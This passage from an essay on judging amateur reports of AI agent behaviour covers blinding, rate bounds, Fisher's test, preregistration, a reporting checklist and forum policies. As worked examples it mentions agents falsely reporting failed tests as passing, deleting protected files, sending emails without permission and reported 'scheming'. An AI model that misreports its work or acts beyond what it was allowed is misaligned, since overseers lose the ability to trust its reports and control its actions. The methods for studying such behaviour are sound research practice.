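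If an operator correctly guesses the version for 16 or more of the twenty transcripts, he can probably recognise the versions, because he would get that many right by chance less than 1 percent of the time. He shouldn't discard the runs he guessed correctly, because those may be the ones in which the persona had the largest effect. The reviewers of the microdosing study asked about excluding such data, and *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* records the researchers' reply that they had kept all of it.

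How he recognised the versions also matters. If one is chattier, he may guess from its tone and then read disobedience into an unclear reply, much as a volunteer with tense muscles might decide that he feels creative. But if he guesses correctly because one version keeps ignoring instructions, he has noticed the effect he was looking for, and correcting for his guess would hide a real result.

Measures that depend less on judgement are safer. In the microdosing study, neither the drug nor participants' guesses about whether they had taken it significantly affected their results on computerised tests of thinking. An operator could have a program check whether the agent changed a file it was told to leave alone. He could also have the script tell a random half of the agents in each group to be chatty, so that tone reveals less about which group an agent is in. This resembles an active placebo,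 which Szigeti and colleagues suggested for future trials. An active placebo produces noticeable sensations without the supposed benefit, so participants who feel something can't conclude from this that they took the drug.

Self-blinding can't help with a report on a single agent that has already run for two months, because there was no second configuration to compare it with. Switching the persona file each week wouldn't help much either, since notes written under one version would still be in the agent's memory under the other. Few hobbyists could manage enough separate two-month runs for a proper test, but twenty of them could do it together, as the microdosers did, each running one agent while someone else keeps the list of which agent has which configuration. They should set up their agents separately, because three of the microdosers prepared their envelopes together and all made the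 same mistake.

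## What the cases share, and the standards that follow

Nearly all the observers in these cases seem to have been honest, and many kept careful records, but their claims had very different outcomes. For claims that nobody has yet tested decisively, the table gives a check that would help.

| Case | Claim | Main threat | Deciding check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude agents | Cause: agents get stranger the longer they run | Wording, context and other agents changed too | None yet; the same request in saved contexts | Undecided |
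| Clever Hans | Cause: he taps correctly because he can count | Cues from the questioner | Questioners who didn't know the answer | Right about the taps, wrong about the cause |
| Nim Chimpsky | Cause: he combines signs because he has learned grammar | Prompts from his teachers | Video that also showed the teachers | Real signs, mostly prompted or copied |
| Gemini's "panic" | Cause: low health makes it reason worse | Harder places, longer contexts | None yet; saved games that differ only in health | Undecided |
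| Claude Code | Occurrence and cause: it got worse because Anthropic cut its thinking | New model, new workload | Anthropic's investigation | Right about a decline, partly right about the cause |
| Alzahrani's agent | Cause, at most: reused context goes with more output | Duplicate records | A different rule for duplicates | The link shrank or vanished |
| Moltbook | Cause: humans prompted the viral posts | Schedules and an outage also affect timing | None yet; agents with known prompting | Undecided |
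| Incidents on X | Frequency: scheming rose fivefold | More users, more posting | None yet; random samples of sessions | More reports, unknown rate |
| N-rays | Occurrence: the rays brighten a spark | Observers knew what to expect | Secretly removing the prism | No effect |
| Water memory | Occurrence: an absent antibody sets off cells | Staff knew which tube was which | Coded tubes | No reliable effect |
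| L'Aigle | Occurrence: stones fell from the sky | Rumour | A map of the finds, comparison with local rock | True |
| Galaxy Zoo | Frequency: more spirals turn anticlockwise | A bias all the volunteers shared | Mirrored pictures | No real surplus found |
| Hastings birds | Occurrence: collectors found very rare birds there | Imported skins, selective publication | Comparison with other places and periods | Suspicious as a whole, undecided bird by bird |
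| Microdosing | Cause: small doses improve well-being | Expectation | Capsules the users couldn't tell apart | They felt better, but so did the placebo group |

Hans did tap the right answers and the microdosers did feel better, but the observers were wrong about the cause. Blondlot and Benveniste were wrong about the event itself. The villagers around L'Aigle were right about the falling stones, though scholars had dismissed such stories. How odd a claim sounded was a poor guide to whether it was true, since N-rays seemed fairly ordinary in 1903 and falling stones had not.

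Collecting more evidence of the same kind didn't settle these questions. Nim's teachers and Galaxy Zoo's volunteers made thousands of records, but the later records had the same flaw as the earlier ones. A small change that the observer couldn't see, such as a missing prism or a mirrored picture, was much more useful. Most of the undecided cases about agents remain so because nobody has made such a change.

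### What each kind of claim should require

A claim that an agent did something needs an authentic and complete transcript. It should run from the operator's first relevant instruction to the aftermath, and include tool results, automatic prompts and anything the operator sent through another channel. Later editing is easier to detect if someone else holds a copy, or if the operator gave an outsider the final hash of a hash chain. Readers can ask for less when little depends on the claim, such as a report that an agent posted a useless link.

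Even a perfect transcript isn't enough if someone has to judge whether the event took place, for example whether an agent "sulked". That person should score the transcript blind.

A frequency claim needs a denominator, meaning the number of chances the agent had, and several runs that shared no notes, accounts or messages. Suppose an operator starts 60 separate runs and no agent deletes a protected file in any of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If one run in 20 normally included a deletion, the chance of 60 clean runs would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate *p* at which that chance is exactly 5 percent:

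(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So he can reasonably report a rate between zero and about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit. One agent that ran for 60 days without a deletion is much weaker evidence. It counts as a single run when estimating how such agents behave over 60 days, and using 1 instead of 60 in the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent.

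A causal claim needs a comparison in which one thing changes. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a long history makes an agent more willing to join the fake-government stunt. He makes the request in identical words in ten fresh runs and ten long ones, and gets 9 refusals from the fresh agents and 3 from the others. With Fisher's exact test, he can work out how often luck alone would produce a gap this large. There were 12 refusals in 20 runs. If history made no difference, those refusals could have landed on any 12 of the 20, which gives 125,970 possibilities. These are the ones at least as uneven as his result:

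| Refusals in fresh runs | Refusals in long runs | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 |
| **Total** | | **2,490** |

Dividing 2,490 by 125,970 gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.02, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But if the scorer reclassifies one of the nine refusals as "reluctant agreement", *p* rises to 0.07. With samples this small, one judgement call can decide the result, which is a good reason to have someone score the replies blind. And if the long runs also went through compaction, he has shown that something about those runs matters, but not what it is.

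A claim about motive requires tests of the rival explanations. Take an agent that reports that its code passed the tests when it had failed them:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The agent is trying to look successful | False reports become rarer when it knows that someone will rerun the tests |
| It misreads the output | It also reports some passing tests as failures |
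| Compaction removed the result | False reports come only after compaction |
| "All tests pass" is just how it ends a task | It writes this even when the task was to produce a failing test |

The last row is particularly useful. Programmers often write a test that fails on purpose, to reproduce a bug. An agent that wanted to look successful would report that failure, but one repeating a stock phrase wouldn't. Several explanations can be partly right, so the operator should compare how much each change affects the rate. Even if only the first explanation holds up, the operator has shown that the agent behaves as though it were trying to look successful, which is usually all its supervisor needs to know.

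### Preregistration

An operator with two months of logs can compare hundreds of things. If he makes 20 unrelated comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, he has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. He can also keep adjusting a single comparison until it shows an effect. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a simulation in which five common kinds of choice, such as adding observations or dropping a condition, raised the rate of false positives from 5 percent to over 60 percent.

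Repeating an experiment with AI agents takes almost no time or money. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to base an estimate on a number they have just seen. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model, the system prompt and the question, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the opposite effect. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

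Preregistering the hypothesis, the method and the analysis removes much of this freedom. Some of the best-known evidence for this comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements in heart medicine, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were preregistered and 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were preregistered, and only 2 found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 could have reported success, which is close to the earlier share.

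That is strong evidence that a free choice of outcome can affect results, but weaker evidence that registration caused the whole drop. Anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin showed that the use of placebos had barely changed, but approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so there may have been fewer good drugs to test.

Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration called a Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone collects data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported it in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles. Part of that gap must come from the promise to publish, since researchers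 often don't publish negative results. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt.

Preregistration without such a promise has a less impressive record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with similar ones that weren't preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69 percent with preregistration and 68 percent without. Those figures include secondary results, which could hide a difference in the hypotheses researchers cared about most. The preregistered studies were better planned, though. Their median sample was 216 people instead of 116, and more than twice as many included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

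One likely reason for the mixed record is that often nobody checks the plans. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) examined a registry for research on psychic powers. Its staff review each plan, send nearly all of them back for changes, and don't let researchers withdraw a plan once testing has begun. The registered studies supported 16 percent of their 100 hypotheses, compared with 46.6 percent of 204 in unregistered work. Parapsychology is a useful test of registration because, if psychic powers don't exist, every positive result is an error. Even 16 percent is well above the roughly 5 percent expected by chance, so registration didn't remove every source of error. Watt helped found the registry, and she and Wiseman classified the studies themselves, so their expectations may also have influenced the results.

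Critics of preregistration make some good points. Szollosi and Donkin argue in *Is preregistration worthwhile?* that how much a test tells us depends on how well it represents the theory. If an operator plans to measure self-awareness by counting the word "I", announcing the plan early doesn't make it a better measure. Maziarz adds that researchers often depart from their plans without mentioning it, and that they can choose in advance whichever design seems likely to produce something new. Lakens (2024) replies that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how easily the prediction could have failed. For amateur reports, this is the important benefit, because a reader who has the plan can see whether the agent's behavior could have proved the operator wrong, even if writing the plan didn't make the operator more objective.

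Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a version that works, and that publishing the final code doesn't reveal the search. Even with preregistration, an operator could search first and register only the version that worked, so she proposes that researchers state how many prompts and models they had already tried.

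### Preregistering halfway through a run

Suppose an operator suspects on day 60 that his agent sends emails without permission more often after compaction. He can use the logs he has already read to write a good rule for the next 60 days, but it is too late to preregister a prediction about those logs.

1. He explores the old logs as freely as he likes and keeps a list of everything he looked for, including the ideas that came to nothing.
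2. He writes a counting rule. For example, an event is an email sent without a yes from him in the same task, a chance is any task in which the agent sends an email, and "after compaction" means within 20 turns of it.
3. He tries the rule on the old logs and rewrites it wherever he can't decide how to classify something.
4. He sets an end date, day 120, and states what result would count against him.
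5. He decides what to do about likely problems. If the provider changes the model, he will report the periods before and after separately. If there are fewer than 30 emails by day 120, he will continue to day 150.
6. He asks someone sceptical to look for gaps, posts the plan publicly, and changes nothing that the plan doesn't allow for.

Vaccaro recommends if-then rules like those in step 5 for studies that have to adapt partway through. The builder should report days 1 to 60 as exploration and only the later days as a test. Since he now has a prediction to defend, a script or another person should do the counting.

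This would test whether a pattern in one agent continues. But compaction tends to happen late in long tasks, so even a clear result wouldn't prove that compaction was the cause. To test that, he would need to compare copies of the same saved agent with and without compaction.

### Seventeen teams with an AI teammate

Few amateurs could run a randomised trial alone, but a fairly small group could. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) added an AI teammate called Alex Ivy to 17 teams of undergraduates, who met weekly to solve a problem in about ten minutes of online chat. Nine teams, chosen at random, got a version that challenged quick agreement, and the other eight got one that encouraged quiet members to speak. Alex kept the same role every week but didn't remember individual students.

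Students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session. Its teams also reported worse collaboration than the others at first, but better collaboration by the last session analyzed. A one-day test would have missed this reversal and probably led to the conclusion that the encouraging version was simply worse.

The data covered 48 students, but the researchers used the team as the unit of analysis because they had randomised teams. To see whether the reversal could be luck, they shuffled the two labels among the 17 teams 10,000 times. A pattern as strong appeared in about 1.5 percent of the shuffles. The method needs no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and it would work equally well for agents run by different hobbyists.

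The study has some of the problems of an amateur report, but its readers can see them. The researchers revised Alex after the first session and left out another session because of a technical fault. They argue that the revision doesn't bias the comparison because both versions changed at the same time. That seems right for the helpfulness ratings but less convincing for the reversal, since the revision could have improved the encouraging version more, and only one of the four sessions they analysed came before it. The teams may also have bonded over an irritating teammate, which students described as an "annoying cheerleader". No team worked without Alex, so the study can't show whether having an AI teammate helped. Nixon and colleagues decline to call their results confirmed, because they used the same data to find the patterns and to test them.

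A group of hobbyists could use the same design to compare two persona files, but they would need enough people. With six operators, three for each file, there are only 20 ways to assign the files, so the most extreme result has a two-sided *p* of 2 in 20, or 0.1. With eight operators, four for each file, there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible *p* is 0.03. Having seventeen operators leaves some room for differences in how the agents behave.

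### How far a report should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks that one in ten claims of a certain kind is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then appears that would be four times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives the new odds:

- After the report, the odds are 1 × 4 to 9, or 4 to 9. That is a probability of 4/13, or 31 percent.
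- After an independent replication with a likelihood ratio of 10, they are 40 to 9. That is 40/49, or 82 percent.

Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true. Operators publish convincing reports of 80 of the true ones and 180 of the 900 false ones, so 80 of the 260 reports are right. Someone then tries to replicate all 260 and succeeds with half of the true claims and one in 20 of the false ones, which leaves 40 true claims and 9 false ones.

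The starting odds are a judgement, and they matter a lot. A reader who starts at 1 to 99 would reach only 29 percent after both steps. The likelihood ratios can also be much lower than they look. The strangest story from thousands of operators would probably have appeared whether or not the claim behind it is true, so its ratio is close to 1. A replication that copies the original's mistake, such as a leading prompt, will also produce the same behaviour either way, so the reader should stay at 31 percent.

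### A reporting checklist

Medical journals have checklists for reports about one person, including CARE for case reports and CENT for trials in which a single patient alternates between treatments. Two of their requirements are especially useful for agents. CARE requires a dated timeline, and CENT requires the order of the treatment periods and anything that might carry over between them. With an agent, the usual carry-over is whatever it wrote in its memory files.

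| Item | What the operator should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main claim, and whether it is about occurrence, frequency, cause or motive |
| System | Exact model and harness versions, settings, permissions, and the full persona and instruction files, with the date of every change |
| Runs | The number of fresh starts, with dates, including runs he abandoned |
| Timeline | Every intervention on every channel, including repairs and casual chat |
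| Chances | Hours of operation, number of tasks, and how often the event could have happened but didn't |
| Comparison | What he changed, what stayed the same, how he chose the order, and what carried over |
| Counting rule | The exact wording, the date he fixed it, and how he handled duplicates and unclear cases |
| Scoring | Who scored the events and what they knew |
| Search | Other prompts, models and measures he tried |
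| Quotations | The messages just before each quoted passage, especially if he calls it unprompted |
| Log | What survives, what is missing, what he removed for privacy, and who else has a copy |
| Rival explanations | The most plausible alternatives, and what result would favour each |
| Authorship | Which parts a model wrote or analysed |
| Interests | Money, products or reputation that depend on the result |

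Most operators won't manage all of this, but a report can still be useful if an item is missing. A report of a single deletion, for example, doesn't need a comparison. But the timeline and the list of changes are very hard to reconstruct later, so an operator should start keeping them on the first day.

### Which reports deserve a closer look

Researchers can't read everything that operators post, so much of the sorting falls to forum moderators. LessWrong, where the report on the three Claude agents appeared, has some of the more detailed rules. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block, even if a person edited it afterwards. Software rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Authors can still use a model for research, code or light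 editing. The earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* lets an AI agent post only in collaboration with a person who puts real effort into the text and vouches for it. It makes an exception for an agent that has thought the matter through and believes that publishing some little-known information would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

The moderators' main reason is that a post is testimony. They draw on the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues that readers care about the mind behind the words as well as the words. An author should be able to tell a reader why he is sure of a claim, rather than having to admit that he didn't write the sentence.

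This reason is especially strong for field reports. When an operator says he left the agent alone for a week, no log can prove it, so his word may be the only evidence. If a model wrote the sentence, readers don't have his word. Testimony matters much less when a report describes a deletion that anyone can look up in a full transcript.

One objection to such filters is that they lose real finds. On LessWrong, nearly all of Vanik's flawed but useful study of Claude Code would have had to go in a labelled block, because Claude wrote it. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, who dictates his drafts and has a model tidy them up, commented that he would take such a label as a sign of a "high probability of slop". He thought several of his own popular posts would have needed it. The moderators told him that those posts were fine and that the detector hadn't flagged them. But newcomers are less likely to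 get a personal ruling, and under the policy their posts will probably be rejected if they consist mostly of AI blocks.

The moderators' worry is still reasonable. One of them said that even well-regarded users had often misjudged whether AI-written text expressed what they meant. Operators can satisfy the rule with little effort by describing in their own words what they saw and did, putting the model's analysis in a block, and linking to the log. Forums could also copy Registered Reports, a format that over 300 journals now accept, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. If moderators promised to feature a report based on its plan, regardless of what the agent then did, operators would have a reason to report dull runs too.

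How strict a filter should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A check is worth making if the probability that the claim is true, multiplied by the loss that catching the fault early would prevent, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose that missing a real fault would leave its users with 50 days of repairs. Reading the transcript takes half a day, so it's worthwhile for any claim with more than a 1 percent chance of being true. A full replication takes 20 days, so it's worthwhile only if that chance is above 40 percent. For the claim at 31 percent, it therefore makes sense to read the transcript but not yet to attempt a replication. If a transcript is three times as likely to hold up for a true claim as for a false one, then finding that it holds up raises the odds from 4:9 to 12:9, a probability of 57 percent, and the replication becomes worthwhile.

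The figures are invented, and real losses are much harder to estimate. Checking one report also takes time from others, so with a thousand reports waiting, researchers should start with those where a day of checking is likely to prevent the most harm. Acting on a claim, for example by accusing a company of hiding something, should require much stronger evidence than looking into it.

Ignoring a true warning can do far more harm than checking a false one, so a report of serious danger deserves some attention even when it is probably wrong. But anyone can make a claim sound dangerous, and if that were enough to earn priority, alarming reports would soon fill the queue. An operator who wants researchers to take a warning seriously can do more by making it easy to check, with the full transcript, the agent's saved state from just before the event, and the exact request that triggered it.
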